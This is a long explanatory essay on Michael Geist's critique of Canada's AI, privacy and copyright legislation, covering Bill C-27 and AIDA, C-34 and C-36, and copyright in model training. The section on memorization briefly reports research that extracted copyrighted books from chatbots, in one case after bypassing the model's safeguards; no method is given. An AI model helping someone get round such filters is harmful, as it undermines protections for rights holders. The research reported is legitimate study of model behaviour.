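# Michael Geist's critique of Canada's AI legislation and digital policy

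## Michael Geist, Bill C-27 and the Canadian law at issue

Michael Geist is a law professor who holds the Canada Research Chair in Internet and E-commerce Law at the University of Ottawa. He writes a blog on technology law, created the podcast *Law Bytes*, and has commented on nearly every Canadian bill that touches artificial intelligence. The most ambitious of these, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have regulated AI systems in the private sector. The federal government tabled it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025 without passing either house of Parliament. Geist has also commented on the online safety and privacy bills that followed in 2026.

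Geist's background is in internet and copyright law. The University of Ottawa's profile, *Michael Geist*, lists him as an adviser to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and as a board member of Internet Archive Canada. He testifies before parliamentary committees in a personal capacity.

Geist first appeared before a House of Commons committee in March 1999 to discuss Bill C-54, which later became the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's privacy law for the private sector. He recalled that appearance when he testified on Bill C-27 on 26 October 2023 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). In 1999 he had warned that poor definitions of consent would lead companies to rely too much on implied consent, which they infer from what a customer does or fails to do. He had also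 objected to broad exceptions and doubted that anyone would enforce the law. He said in 2023 that he had not appreciated that "the policy choices being made back then would last for decades." He thought Parliament was in the same position with AI, and urged it "to get it right rather than to get it fast."

The observation about decades has proved right. PIPEDA is still in force in December 2026, and at that same 2023 hearing the political scientist Colin Bennett was still objecting to implied consent, this time in the bill that would have replaced it. The advice to go slowly is easier to dispute, because delay kept in place the law whose weaknesses Geist had pointed out in 1999. PIPEDA has lasted so long partly because two attempts at reform ran out of time, Bill C-11 in 2021 and Bill C-27 in 2025, as Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* recounts.

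### How a federal bill becomes law

A minister introduces a government bill in the House of Commons at first reading. At second reading, MPs debate its general principle and vote. If it passes, they send it to a committee, which begins by hearing witnesses. Each witness has five minutes for an opening statement and then takes questions. Geist shared his 2023 panel with four other academics. Bill C-27 covered both privacy and AI, and he spent most of his five minutes on privacy and complained that witnesses "seemingly have to pick between privacy and AI."

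The committee then conducts clause-by-clause review, voting on each clause of the bill and on any amendments. The bill returns to the full House for report stage and third reading, then goes through similar stages in the Senate. It becomes law when it receives royal assent.

A statute often leaves details to regulations, which cabinet, a minister or an agency writes after Parliament passes the act. Regulations have legal force, but MPs do not vote on them clause by clause as they do on a bill. In his opening statement to the heritage committee on Bill C-34, which he posted as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist also raised the many issues that the bill leaves to regulation.

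Bill C-27 was still in committee when it lapsed because Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, and bills that have not become law by then lapse.

### The three parts of Bill C-27

Part 1 of the bill contained the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which would have replaced the privacy rules in PIPEDA. Part 2 would have set up a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. Part 3 was AIDA.

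The tribunal would have had three to six members, at least three of them with experience in information and privacy law. According to the Library of Parliament, it would have heard appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and imposed penalties on organizations. Its rulings would have been final, apart from judicial review in the Federal Courts. Some people feared that another layer would slow complaints down. Geist was willing to accept the tribunal if courts treated it as an expert body and deferred to it. He thought delay should be measured by how long a complainant waits for a final, binding result. Under the existing system, a court can hear the whole case afresh after the Commissioner has finished.

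Privacy and AI did have a practical connection. Brenda McPhail of McMaster University, another witness on Geist's panel, compared the privacy act to a tap for AIDA because its consent rules would determine how much personal information companies could collect and feed into AI systems.

### AIDA's duties, applied to a hiring tool

AIDA covered AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, but excluded federal government institutions, along with products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the wording of the bill together with later changes to it. As tabled, the bill defined an AI system as technology that processes "data related to human activities", with at least some autonomy, through machine learning or another technique,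 to generate content or to make decisions, recommendations or predictions. If a Toronto company built a program that reads résumés and scores job applicants, and sold it to retail chains in several provinces, the program would plainly fit this definition. The company would be responsible for the program as its designer, and a retailer would also be responsible if it managed the program's operation in the course of interprovincial trade.

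One duty, in section 6, would have applied whether or not a system was high-impact. If the company used anonymized data, such as old applications with names and other identifying details removed, it would have had to establish measures for how it anonymized and managed the data. Regulations would have set the standard for those measures.

Section 7 then required the company to assess whether its program was a high-impact system. Most of the remaining duties depended on the result, but the company could not have determined it from the bill, which defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in the regulations". No such regulations existed. The government indicated its likely criteria in a companion paper, which the law firm DLA Piper summarized in *Canada releases companion paper on Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023). They included the severity of possible harm,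 the scale of use, the effect on human rights and on vulnerable people, and whether other laws already dealt with the risk. The companion paper also named systems that screen people for employment among the four types most likely to qualify. But it had no legal force, and a later cabinet could have chosen different criteria. In November 2023 the minister proposed listing the classes of high-impact system in a schedule to the act itself.

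If the program did qualify, section 8 required the company to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of "harm" and "biased output", both of which the bill defined. Harm meant physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, or economic loss. Biased output meant output that treated someone adversely, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as sex, race or disability. A program that gave women lower scores would meet that definition unless the company could justify the difference. A program that marked down gaps in employment might also meet it, if the gaps belonged mostly to women who had taken time off to raise children. An adjustment that was meant to reduce a group's disadvantage, and did reduce it, would not count as bias. The company would still not have known how to test for bias, or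 how large a difference between groups the law would allow, because it had to take its measures "in accordance with the regulations".

Section 9 added a duty to monitor whether people followed those measures and whether the measures worked. Again, details such as how often to check would have come later.

Section 10 required the company to keep records describing its measures in general terms and giving the reasons for its assessment under section 7. A company that decided its program was not high-impact still had to record why.

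Section 11, the most specific of these provisions, required the company to publish a plain-language description of the program on a public website. The description had to cover the program's intended use, the kinds of content, decisions, recommendations or predictions it was meant to produce, and the steps taken to reduce risk. A retailer that ran the program had to publish a similar description of its actual use. Regulations could set the timing and add further items. Section 11 did not require either business to tell an applicant that software had scored her.

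Finally, section 12 of the tabled text required whoever was responsible for a high-impact system to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if its use resulted, or was likely to result, in "material harm". The act's statement of purposes used the phrase "serious harm" instead. AIDA defined neither term, and regulations would have settled what counted as material. If the program wrongly rejected two hundred qualified applicants, the company could argue either way about whether it had to report. Bias alone would not have triggered the duty, since section 12 covered only harm.

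The minister, by default the Minister of Industry, would have enforced all this. The minister could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense, require the company to act on the findings, and order it to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also appoint a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegate most of these powers to that official, but did not have to.

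The bill set maximum fines for breaches of sections 6 to 12, and higher maximums for three general offences that applied to any AI system. The first was possessing personal information for use in AI while knowing or believing that it came from a crime. The second was making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about whether it was, if the harm then occurred. The third was using a system to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss.

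| Offence | Organization, on indictment | Organization, on summary conviction | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sections 6 to 12 | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater | $5 million or 2%, whichever is greater | A fine at the court's discretion on indictment; up to $50,000 on summary conviction |
| General offences | $25 million or 5%, whichever is greater | $20 million or 4%, whichever is greater | A fine at the court's discretion, up to five years less a day in prison, or both, on indictment; up to $100,000, two years less a day, or both, on summary conviction |

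Indictment is the procedure for more serious cases, while summary conviction is simpler. An organization could avoid conviction for breaching sections 6 to 12 by showing that it had exercised due diligence. The bill also allowed administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, but left their amounts and the list of violations to regulations.

So in 2022 the Toronto company could have looked up its maximum fine, but not whether most of the duties applied to it. *A Roadmap for AI Regulation in Canada* (2023), by the law firm Fasken, set out the government's two-year timetable after royal assent: six months to consult on regulations, twelve to draft them, three to consult on the drafts and three to bring the first set into force. Regulations do have an advantage, since cabinet can amend them much faster than Parliament can amend a statute, and the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry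 (2023) reported in a letter to the committee that many stakeholders wanted the framework to stay adaptable as the technology changed. But relying on them this heavily means that MPs vote on a law before anyone knows how widely it will apply.

AIDA has lapsed, but general privacy and human rights laws still apply to the hiring tool. Ontario also requires provincially regulated employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring, as the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada notes in *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

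### Copyright terms

Geist has written a good deal about copyright and AI, which Bill C-27 did not deal with, and he uses a few terms repeatedly. Fair dealing is the Canadian rule that permits some uses of a work without permission, for purposes listed in the Copyright Act, including research, private study, education, criticism and news reporting. The use must also be fair, which courts judge by factors such as how much the user copied and whether the copy competes with the original. Fair use, the American rule, lets a court consider a use for any purpose and weigh it under four factors in the statute. Text and data mining is the computer analysis of large collections of works to find patterns, and it usually involves copying the works first. A text and data mining exception allows that copying without the owner's permission, though some versions let rights holders opt their works out.

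### The bills from June 2022 to December 2026

Parliament has passed two narrower AI measures in this period, Bill C-16 against non-consensual sexualized deepfakes and Bill C-25 against AI-enabled misinformation in elections. The broader bills have moved more slowly.

- 16 June 2022: The government introduces Bill C-27.
- 24 April 2023: The House of Commons approves C-27 at second reading, in two recorded votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sends it to the industry committee.
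- 26 September 2023: The committee holds its first meeting on the bill. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* lists 34 meetings over the following year.
- 28 November 2023: The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sends the committee his amendments to AIDA.
- 29 May 2024: The committee pauses clause-by-clause review. According to the AI Safety Gov Tracker, a website that follows AI legislation, it confirmed in November that the pause would last until at least February 2025.
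- 6 January 2025: Prorogation ends Bill C-27.
- 10 June 2026: The government introduces Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which includes duties for AI chatbot services.
- 15 June 2026: The government introduces Bill C-36, its third attempt since 2020 to reform private-sector privacy law. In late August the Parliament of Canada still listed it at second reading in the House, the latest recorded stage.
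- 21 October 2026: MPs begin second-reading debate on C-34. By 5 November the bill is before the heritage committee, which plans at least 16 hours of hearings, as Geist reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).
- 1 December 2026: Geist testifies on C-34.
- 5 December 2026: The heritage committee has one day of public testimony on C-34 left and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass.

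## The case against the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

On 19 April 2023, while MPs were still debating Bill C-27 at second reading, Geist published a blog post urging the government to scrap AIDA. His argument had three premises:

1. AIDA left almost all of its substance to regulations, which the government would need years to write.
2. The government had never held a full public consultation on it.
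3. Parliament could not properly examine privacy reform, a new tribunal and AI regulation in a single bill, least of all before the summer break, when at most 43 sitting days remained.

Geist concluded that the government should drop AIDA, make privacy reform the urgent priority, and hold the consultation it had skipped. Canadians would then discuss the priorities and principles of AI regulation, who should oversee it, and how it could keep up with the technology. If ministers insisted on keeping all three parts of the bill, he wanted the House ethics committee to study privacy and the industry committee to study AI.

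The gaps in the bill as tabled support Geist's first premise. He welcomed the government's companion paper but did not accept it as a substitute for provisions in the bill.

The government disputed the point about consultation. When Geist testified in October 2023, the Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA had gone through more than 300 consultations. He did not say when they took place. Brenda McPhail, who sat on the same panel as Geist, said there had been virtually no public consultation before the government put AIDA into the bill. The signatories of a joint letter published by the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG, 2024) wrote that the government had consulted them inadequately or not at all while developing AIDA. Both accounts can be true if the 300 consultations took place after the bill was written,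 but such consultations would not answer Geist's complaint that the public had no say before the government chose its approach.

Geist's premises make a strong case against rushing the bill but a weaker one for abandoning it, because a committee can spend more than one spring on a bill and add what is missing. Geist wanted to start over because he thought AIDA lacked basics, such as settled principles and a credible regulator, and not just detail. Those who wanted to keep the bill disagreed with him mainly on this point.

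### The letter from Mila

Geist was replying to an open letter that Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, had circulated and published the day before. According to Hemmadi (2023), in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, the letter had 78 signatories, including professors, startup executives and Mila's scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They called AIDA "directionally sound" and saw an advantage in leaving the detail to regulations and standards, because the rules could then adapt to new uses of AI. They warned of significant delays if Parliament did not act before the summer, and argued that an early law would encourage foreign businesses to buy AI systems from Canadian companies.

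The government was involved in the letter. Hemmadi obtained an email in which a Mila executive told prospective signatories that the minister "has solicited the support of [the] Council on Bill C-27", referring to an advisory council that Bengio co-chaired. This involvement makes the number of signatures weaker evidence of what independent experts thought, though it does not make the letter's arguments wrong.

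Geist wrote that he respected the signatories and shared their aim. He thought the bill came from an urge to "do something", regardless of what that was. He also thought the timetable was impossible because 43 days was too short for hearings, clause-by-clause review, the remaining House votes and a second review in the Senate.

How well this reply works depends on the version of the letter. Geist quoted a text that asked parties to "move AIDA forward before the summer". The version in Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023) asked them to "adopt" it. Geist was right that the bill could not be adopted in that time, and the committee did not hold its first meeting on it until late September. But the House did move the bill forward, approving it at second reading six days after the letter appeared.

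Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who sat on the minister's advisory council but did not sign, disputed the argument about adaptability. She told Tech Newsday that "the regulation-making process is not particularly agile" and that the government was asking Parliament for a blank cheque.

The warning about delay has held up better. Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024) reports that Bengio repeated it to the industry committee in February 2024 and urged Parliament to pass AIDA soon with some amendments. If AIDA had become law in the summer of 2024, the first regulations would have come into force by the summer of 2026 under the government's two-year timetable. As of December 2026, Canada has no general AI statute and no bill before Parliament to create one. Geist's advice to start again always risked this outcome.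 It is hard to say how much Canadians lost, because nobody wrote the regulations that would have determined how strict AIDA was.

### The hearings of autumn 2023

The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, opened the hearings on 26 September by promising eight sets of amendments, three on privacy and five on AI. He would define the classes of high-impact system, create separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and bring the bill closer to European rules. Questioning revealed that his department had not drafted the amendments, and that MPs would not see the text until clause-by-clause review, after the last witness had testified. In *Why Industry Minister Champagne Broke the Bill C-27 Hearings*, Geist liked many of the proposals but wanted the committee to suspend its work until it had the wording, because otherwise dozens of witnesses would be commenting on a bill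 the government had already decided to change.

The next day Champagne released a voluntary code that set out six outcomes for companies developing or running generative AI. Geist objected to how the government had made it. Officials had negotiated the code privately over the summer, and the public learned of it only because someone mistakenly posted a notice on a government website and Geist tweeted about it. About four consultation meetings followed, which he expected to produce only minor changes. He also pointed out that the large global AI companies had not signed. The code's one advantage over AIDA was that it could start at once.

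On 28 September the opposition parties interrupted the Privacy Commissioner's testimony to pass a motion giving Champagne five business days to produce his amendments. Like Geist, they wanted to see the amendments, but they did not support his call to suspend the hearings. According to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023), the committee would not agree to a suspension, and several MPs said the legislation was too important to delay.

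Champagne answered on 3 October with a letter that described the amendments and named seven classes of high-impact system, but contained no legal text. On 17 October the Conservative MP Rick Perkins complained to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the letter's passage on general-purpose AI seemed to describe future regulations, not amendments to the bill. The committee asked for the text of the privacy amendments first and agreed to wait for the rest until its hearings turned to AI. The minister's department, ISED (2023), supplied the privacy text on 20 October. When Geist testified six days later, he still had no text of the AIDA amendments to comment on. He told MPs it was one of his hardest committee appearances in a very long time.

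The AIDA amendments, which replaced most of the act's central provisions, arrived on 28 November, two months into the hearings. Witnesses on AI who appeared after that could discuss the actual text, but those who had already testified had not had that chance.

### Search engines, social media and the regulator

The seven classes covered AI systems used for:

- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and promotion
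- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority
- identifying people from biometric information, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, or deciding how prominently to show it
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
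- police work

Most of this list did not surprise Geist, but in *Canada Plans to Regulate Search and Social Media Use of Artificial Intelligence* he objected to the class for online content. He could not see why ranking search results belonged with biased hiring or police use of AI. He noted that the European Union's list of high-risk systems had no such category, while China's rules appeared to cover search and social media. During the debate on its online streaming law, the government had insisted that it would not regulate the algorithms that decide what people see. Under AIDA, a minister could order audits of those algorithms and require a company to act on the findings.

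Geist told the committee that the platforms "unquestionably" needed algorithmic transparency and that anti-competitive behaviour in search results was a serious concern. But he objected to using the high-impact category to address these problems.

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry defended the class in notes that accompanied the November amendments. The Minister argued that a ranking system affects what a whole society reads, even though it may do little to any one person. Moderation software can also treat people who describe violence they have suffered the same as people who promote it. The duties would vary with the risk, so a search engine would not necessarily face the same requirements as a police force.

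That last point answers part of Geist's objection. His comparison with Europe is also incomplete, because the EU regulates ranking algorithms through a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their systems and submit to audits. Canada would have been unusual only in putting such rules in an AI statute. The part of his argument that still holds is about power over speech. In the notes, the minister gave good reasons for someone to examine these systems, but did not explain why a cabinet minister should be able to order changes to them.

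This is one reason why his call for independent enforcement matters, although he mentioned it only briefly in his testimony. Scassa had explained more fully in April that the minister responsible for enforcing AIDA was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The November amendments partly addressed this problem by giving the power to investigate and audit companies to the AI and Data Commissioner, who could refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. But the Commissioner would still have worked inside the industry department, and the minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix or withdraw their systems.

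### What the amendments left to regulations

Naming the classes answered part of Geist's complaint about missing substance. The Toronto company with the résumé-scoring program would have known from the act itself that its product was high-impact. Some of the new duties were also clear without further rules. For example, if a person could mistake an AI system for a human, its operator would have had to tell that person it was AI.

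But Geist had understood from the October letter that the government would drop the later regulatory step, and the November text kept it. Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, after weighing criteria much like those in the companion paper. Companies could tell from the amendments whether the act applied to them, but could learn much less about how to comply. The amended bill set eight requirements for a company to meet before it first put a high-impact system on the market, and six of them referred directly to regulations. The company would have had to assess possible harms, reduce them, allow for human oversight and show that the system was reliable, all to standards that did not yet exist.

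### Other grounds for rejecting the bill

Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer in Toronto, also found the October letter inadequate, writing in *Government proposals to amend AIDA* (2023) that it did little to cure a "structural defect" in the bill concerning the role of Parliament. His concern was close to Geist's, but it does not depend on how long regulations take. If the problem is that cabinet makes decisions that belong to elected members, writing the regulations quickly would not fix it.

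McPhail thought the bill covered too little. It excluded systems below the high-impact threshold, and it defined harm as harm to individuals, which left out harm to communities. She recommended bringing law enforcement agencies under it. She pointed to the Toronto Police Service as a better model, which sorts AI systems into several levels of risk and rules some out entirely. She also mentioned recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, as an everyday technology that might deserve regulation because of its cumulative effect on elections. Geist thought those algorithms did not belong in the high-impact category.

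In *Missed Opportunities in AI Regulation* (2025), Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber of McGill University criticized the bill's economic assumptions. They argued that the government promised shared prosperity while favouring the AI industry and leaving out workers' rights. A longer consultation would not have satisfied them unless it also changed whom the law was meant to benefit.

Most of these critics objected to the lack of consultation, and many wanted the government to start over. The 30 organizations and experts in ICLMG's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* asked MPs to separate AIDA from the privacy bill and redraft it, much as Geist had. But the critics did not agree on what a new act should cover, and a consultation would have had to settle that before anyone could write one.

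### The comparison with Europe

Geist returned to AIDA when he testified to the industry committee in March 2026. In his opening statement, which he posted on his blog as *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (Geist, 2026), he told MPs that Bill C-27 "largely mirrored the EU approach that has failed to find broad global support." He warned them against reviving the bill under another name and said that even France had slowly backed away from the EU's AI Act.

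The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models. AIDA as tabled resembled it only loosely, with no list of high-risk uses and no outright ban on particular uses. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments that brought the bill much closer to the EU act, which was part of their purpose. They added the list and the rules for general-purpose systems, and copied European ideas about when duties begin and what happens when someone substantially modifies a system. Geist's description therefore fits the amended bill, which later died, better than the version he first opposed. In 2023 he had complained, among other things, that the class for search and social media departed from the European model.

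His judgement about Europe has some support. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These are the duties most like AIDA's. If Parliament had passed AIDA in 2024 and the government had kept to its timetable, Canadian companies would have faced such rules before European companies did.

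Still, the EU has not abandoned its act. The same amending law added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which began to apply this month. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), signed by 52 organizations, experts and academics, urged the European Commission to enforce the act instead of delaying it. Outside Europe, South Korea has had a law in force since January 2026 that places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, so the approach has spread somewhat, though Geist is right that it has not spread widely. Its popularity abroad matters mainly for trade, and is weak evidence of whether such rules protect people from a biased hiring program.

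### Privacy reform and the data that comes out of AI

The privacy reform that Geist wanted Parliament to put first lapsed together with AIDA. He had warned against tying the two together, but the bundling cannot fully explain the failure, since the earlier privacy bill, C-11, had no AI act attached and also died. Geist told MPs in 2023 that the government had never seriously tried to advance C-11, and that privacy tends to lose priority because it wins few votes.

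By 2026 he had also changed his view of what a privacy law should do about AI. In *Is Data De-Identification Dead?*, Geist (2026) distinguished the personal data that goes into AI systems from the personal information that comes out. Privacy law has long been based on the assumption that an organization can use data safely once it has removed names and other identifiers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney weakened that assumption in 1997, when she identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching supposedly anonymous hospital data with voter rolls. She later showed that postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans. Geist argues that AI has made it routine to identify people from supposedly anonymous data. He cites a February 2026 study from ETH Zurich in which AI agents matched anonymous online accounts to real people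 with up to 90 per cent precision, in minutes rather than the hours a skilled investigator would have needed.

Earlier Canadian bills would have prohibited organizations from deliberately re-identifying people, but an AI system can re-identify someone while answering an ordinary question, by combining pieces of public information that are harmless separately. Geist therefore suggests looser rules for training data, with some universal limits and real transparency, in exchange for stricter rules on outputs. The output rules would include restrictions on compiling and disclosing inferred profiles, and what he calls inference auditing. He has not set out how such an audit would work. Presumably an auditor would give a system scattered, anonymous facts about test subjects, see whether it could identify them or guess something sensitive such as an illness, and require changes if it could.

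One difficulty is that inputs and outputs are not so separate. Vivek Krishnamurthy, another law professor on Geist's 2023 panel, pointed out that models can retain their training data and reproduce it if a user prompts them persistently. Looser rules for training would then create some of the risks that an audit of outputs has to catch. Geist's emphasis has also changed. In 2023 he told MPs that warnings about harm to innovation were "just the basic playbook on privacy rules", but in 2026 he gave competitiveness as a reason to relax the rules on training data, and noted that Japan, Britain and the EU were moving in that direction.

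Geist also gives privacy law priority over data centres. Supporters of "data sovereignty" often argue that Canada should build its own computing infrastructure to keep control of Canadian data. Geist told the committee in March 2026 that if Canadian privacy law does not govern how a company uses the data, "the servers could be in Gatineau and it wouldn't matter." His point is sound, but the law must also apply to the company. Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition database from online photographs, had broken Canadian law. Krishnamurthy cited Clearview as a case where the firm's location raised doubts about how far that law applied.

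### Why Bill C-36 may not take effect until 2030

Bill C-36, introduced in June 2026, contains much of what Geist had asked for. Its definition of personal information includes inferences about a person. The bill would also let people ask for human review of automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*, it has no successor to AIDA but requires organizations to explain certain automated predictions, recommendations and decisions to the people they affect. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues in *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* that broad exceptions for business activities weaken this requirement.

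Geist objects mainly to the timing. The government wants to move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to the Digital Safety Commission, which does not exist yet. Geist (2026) traced the steps in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays*. Parliament must first pass a different bill, C-34, which creates the Commission. Cabinet must then establish the Commission, appoint its members and fund it, and the Commission must hire staff and adopt rules. Cabinet must wait until the Commission is established before it can add privacy to the Commission's mandate and, by a further order, bring the new privacy law into force. Someone must then take charge of enforcing that law, and some rights, such as moving one's data to a competitor, will need still more regulations.

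In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, Geist (2026) estimated that the bill would take a year, the regulations to set up the Commission another 18 months, and the Commission at least two more years to acquire expertise in privacy. Counted from June 2026, that timeline runs to the end of 2030 at the earliest. Until then, companies would have no duty under the new law to explain an automated decision.

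The least certain part of this estimate is the two years for expertise, which is Geist's guess about how long a new regulator needs. The bill does not require cabinet to wait that long. Officials expect the Commission to take 12 to 18 months to set up, so a government in a hurry could bring the privacy law into force in 2028 or 2029, though perhaps with few people ready to enforce it. The year he allows for Parliament looks realistic, or even generous, since C-34 is still in committee six months after its introduction. Geist thinks a separate privacy bill, with the existing Commissioner in charge, could have been operating within about a year.

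## Copyright and the training of AI models

While MPs were studying Bill C-27, the federal government held a separate consultation on copyright and generative AI between October 2023 and January 2024, as HillNotes' *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. In his submission, Geist (2024), in *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made three claims:

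- Parliament should add a text and data mining exception that covers commercial use. A parliamentary committee recommended an exception in 2019, and Geist called it long overdue.
- Parliament should not otherwise legislate on the use of copyright works in large language models while courts are deciding whether that use infringes.
- Parliament should not legislate on what the models produce, because they rarely reproduce works from their training data.

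He has since taken much the same position before committees of both houses. In October 2025 he also argued on cultural grounds that Canada will become less visible in AI systems unless developers train them on Canadian works.

### An exception before the courts rule

In 2019, as part of a review of the Copyright Act, the committee asked the government to let people use lawfully acquired works for "informational analysis". Geist argued that without such a rule, Canadian developers must either risk infringement or train on less data, which produces weaker and more biased systems. Japan, Singapore and the EU had passed exceptions, and the United States and Israel relied on fair use. Geist also thought that this analysis does copyright owners no harm, because its purpose is not to republish their works or compete with them.

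Geist pointed out that nearly all the foreign companies on the government's list of AI suppliers came from countries that allow text and data mining. This does little to support the case for a Canadian copyright exception, because 87 of the 121 companies on the list were Canadian and were included without one.

The harder problem is that Geist wants Parliament to wait on copyright changes that help rights holders, but not on the one that helps developers. In March 2026 he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that calls for copyright reform on language models were "premature", and in the next sentence suggested adding a text and data mining exception, which is also a copyright reform. If a Toronto company copies ten thousand novels to train a commercial model, the novelists can now ask a court whether the copying was fair dealing. Under a broad exception,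 they would lose before a court had considered that question.

His best defence is in a later post, *AI Without Canada*, where Geist (2026) wrote that most text and data mining for AI training would probably already qualify as fair dealing. If so, an exception would only clarify the law, while a duty to get permission first would change it. But this assumes that the courts would agree with him. Access Copyright, which licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers, argued in its submission to ISED's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that training is not fair dealing and that Parliament should not add an exception. The courts can confirm Geist's view without an exception if he is right, whereas an exception would take a right away from copyright owners if he is wrong.

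A narrower exception would remove most of the conflict. Parliament could allow text and data mining for research, search or translation and let the courts decide about generative models. The 2019 committee, which wrote before ChatGPT existed, may have had such uses in mind. Geist does not make this distinction in his submission, since he asks for an exception that serves AI companies as well as researchers.

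SOCAN, which collects licence fees for songwriters, composers and music publishers, has been more consistent about waiting for the courts. Its lawyer Julia Werneburg, who testified beside Geist at the Senate's transport and communications committee in April 2026, said an exception would stop rights holders from negotiating licences "before we have even seen clarity in the courts." SOCAN does want the government to rule out an exception now, but such a statement would leave judges to interpret the existing law.

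### How often models copy

Geist supported his claim about outputs with two figures that are now several years old. The first came from GitHub's 2021 study of an internal trial of Copilot, its code-writing assistant. About 0.1 per cent of Copilot's suggestions to GitHub employees contained long passages matching its training code.

The other figure came from a 2022 study by Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* They prompted an image generator with random captions, compared the results with 12 million images from its training data, and found a close match for 1.88 per cent of the results. Those 12 million images were only 0.6 per cent of the training data. The researchers could not detect copies of the rest, so the true rate was probably higher. Geist noted the small share but treated it as a weakness that made the figure less worrying.

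Both studies estimated how often copying happens when people are not trying to cause it. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a billion suggestions would include a million copied ones. The estimates do not measure how much of a particular book a model could reproduce for someone who tried to extract it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, later tested this with 17 models and 50 books. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers could reproduce the Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from its opening words.

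Commercial chatbots have filters meant to prevent them from reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them by asking each to continue a book from its opening and then to keep going. They recovered about 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. They recovered nearly the whole book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 per cent. All four models are old now, and these rates may not apply to their successors.

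Geist wrote in 2024 that training leaves little of the original work in a model, "with some exceptions." Researchers later found that the exceptions include some of the most valuable books in print. His claim that ordinary users seldom receive a copy is still plausible, because extracting the text took the researchers effort. But how rarely anyone retrieves the text is irrelevant if a court asks whether the model itself contains a copy of a novel.

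Musicians also worry about competition from AI-generated songs. SOCAN's chief executive, Jennifer Brown, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in May 2026 that, according to services such as Apple and Deezer, more than a third of newly uploaded music is entirely AI-generated. She cited a 2024 study estimating that up to 24 per cent of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. A generated song can take listeners away from a songwriter without copying any of her songs, so evidence that copying is rare does not address this worry.

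### The argument for more Canada in the training data

In *We Need More Canada in the Training Data*, Geist (2025) told the House heritage committee that Canadian content quotas do not suit AI. A broadcaster can play a set share of Canadian songs, but a chatbot composes each answer from what it learned in training or can look up, so Canadian works have to be in the training data. In *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*, Geist (2026) expects that if Canada required licences when other countries did not, Canadian works would become more expensive or harder to include, developers would leave them out, and the models' answers would contain less Canadian content. He also expects that AI development would move abroad.

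Geist cites as a precedent the Online News Act, which required large platforms to pay for news links. Meta responded by blocking news in Canada, and he says conventional news then declined and substitutes increased. The comparison is good in one respect, because Canadian works are a small part of the world's training data, as news was a small part of Facebook. A company therefore loses little by giving them up.

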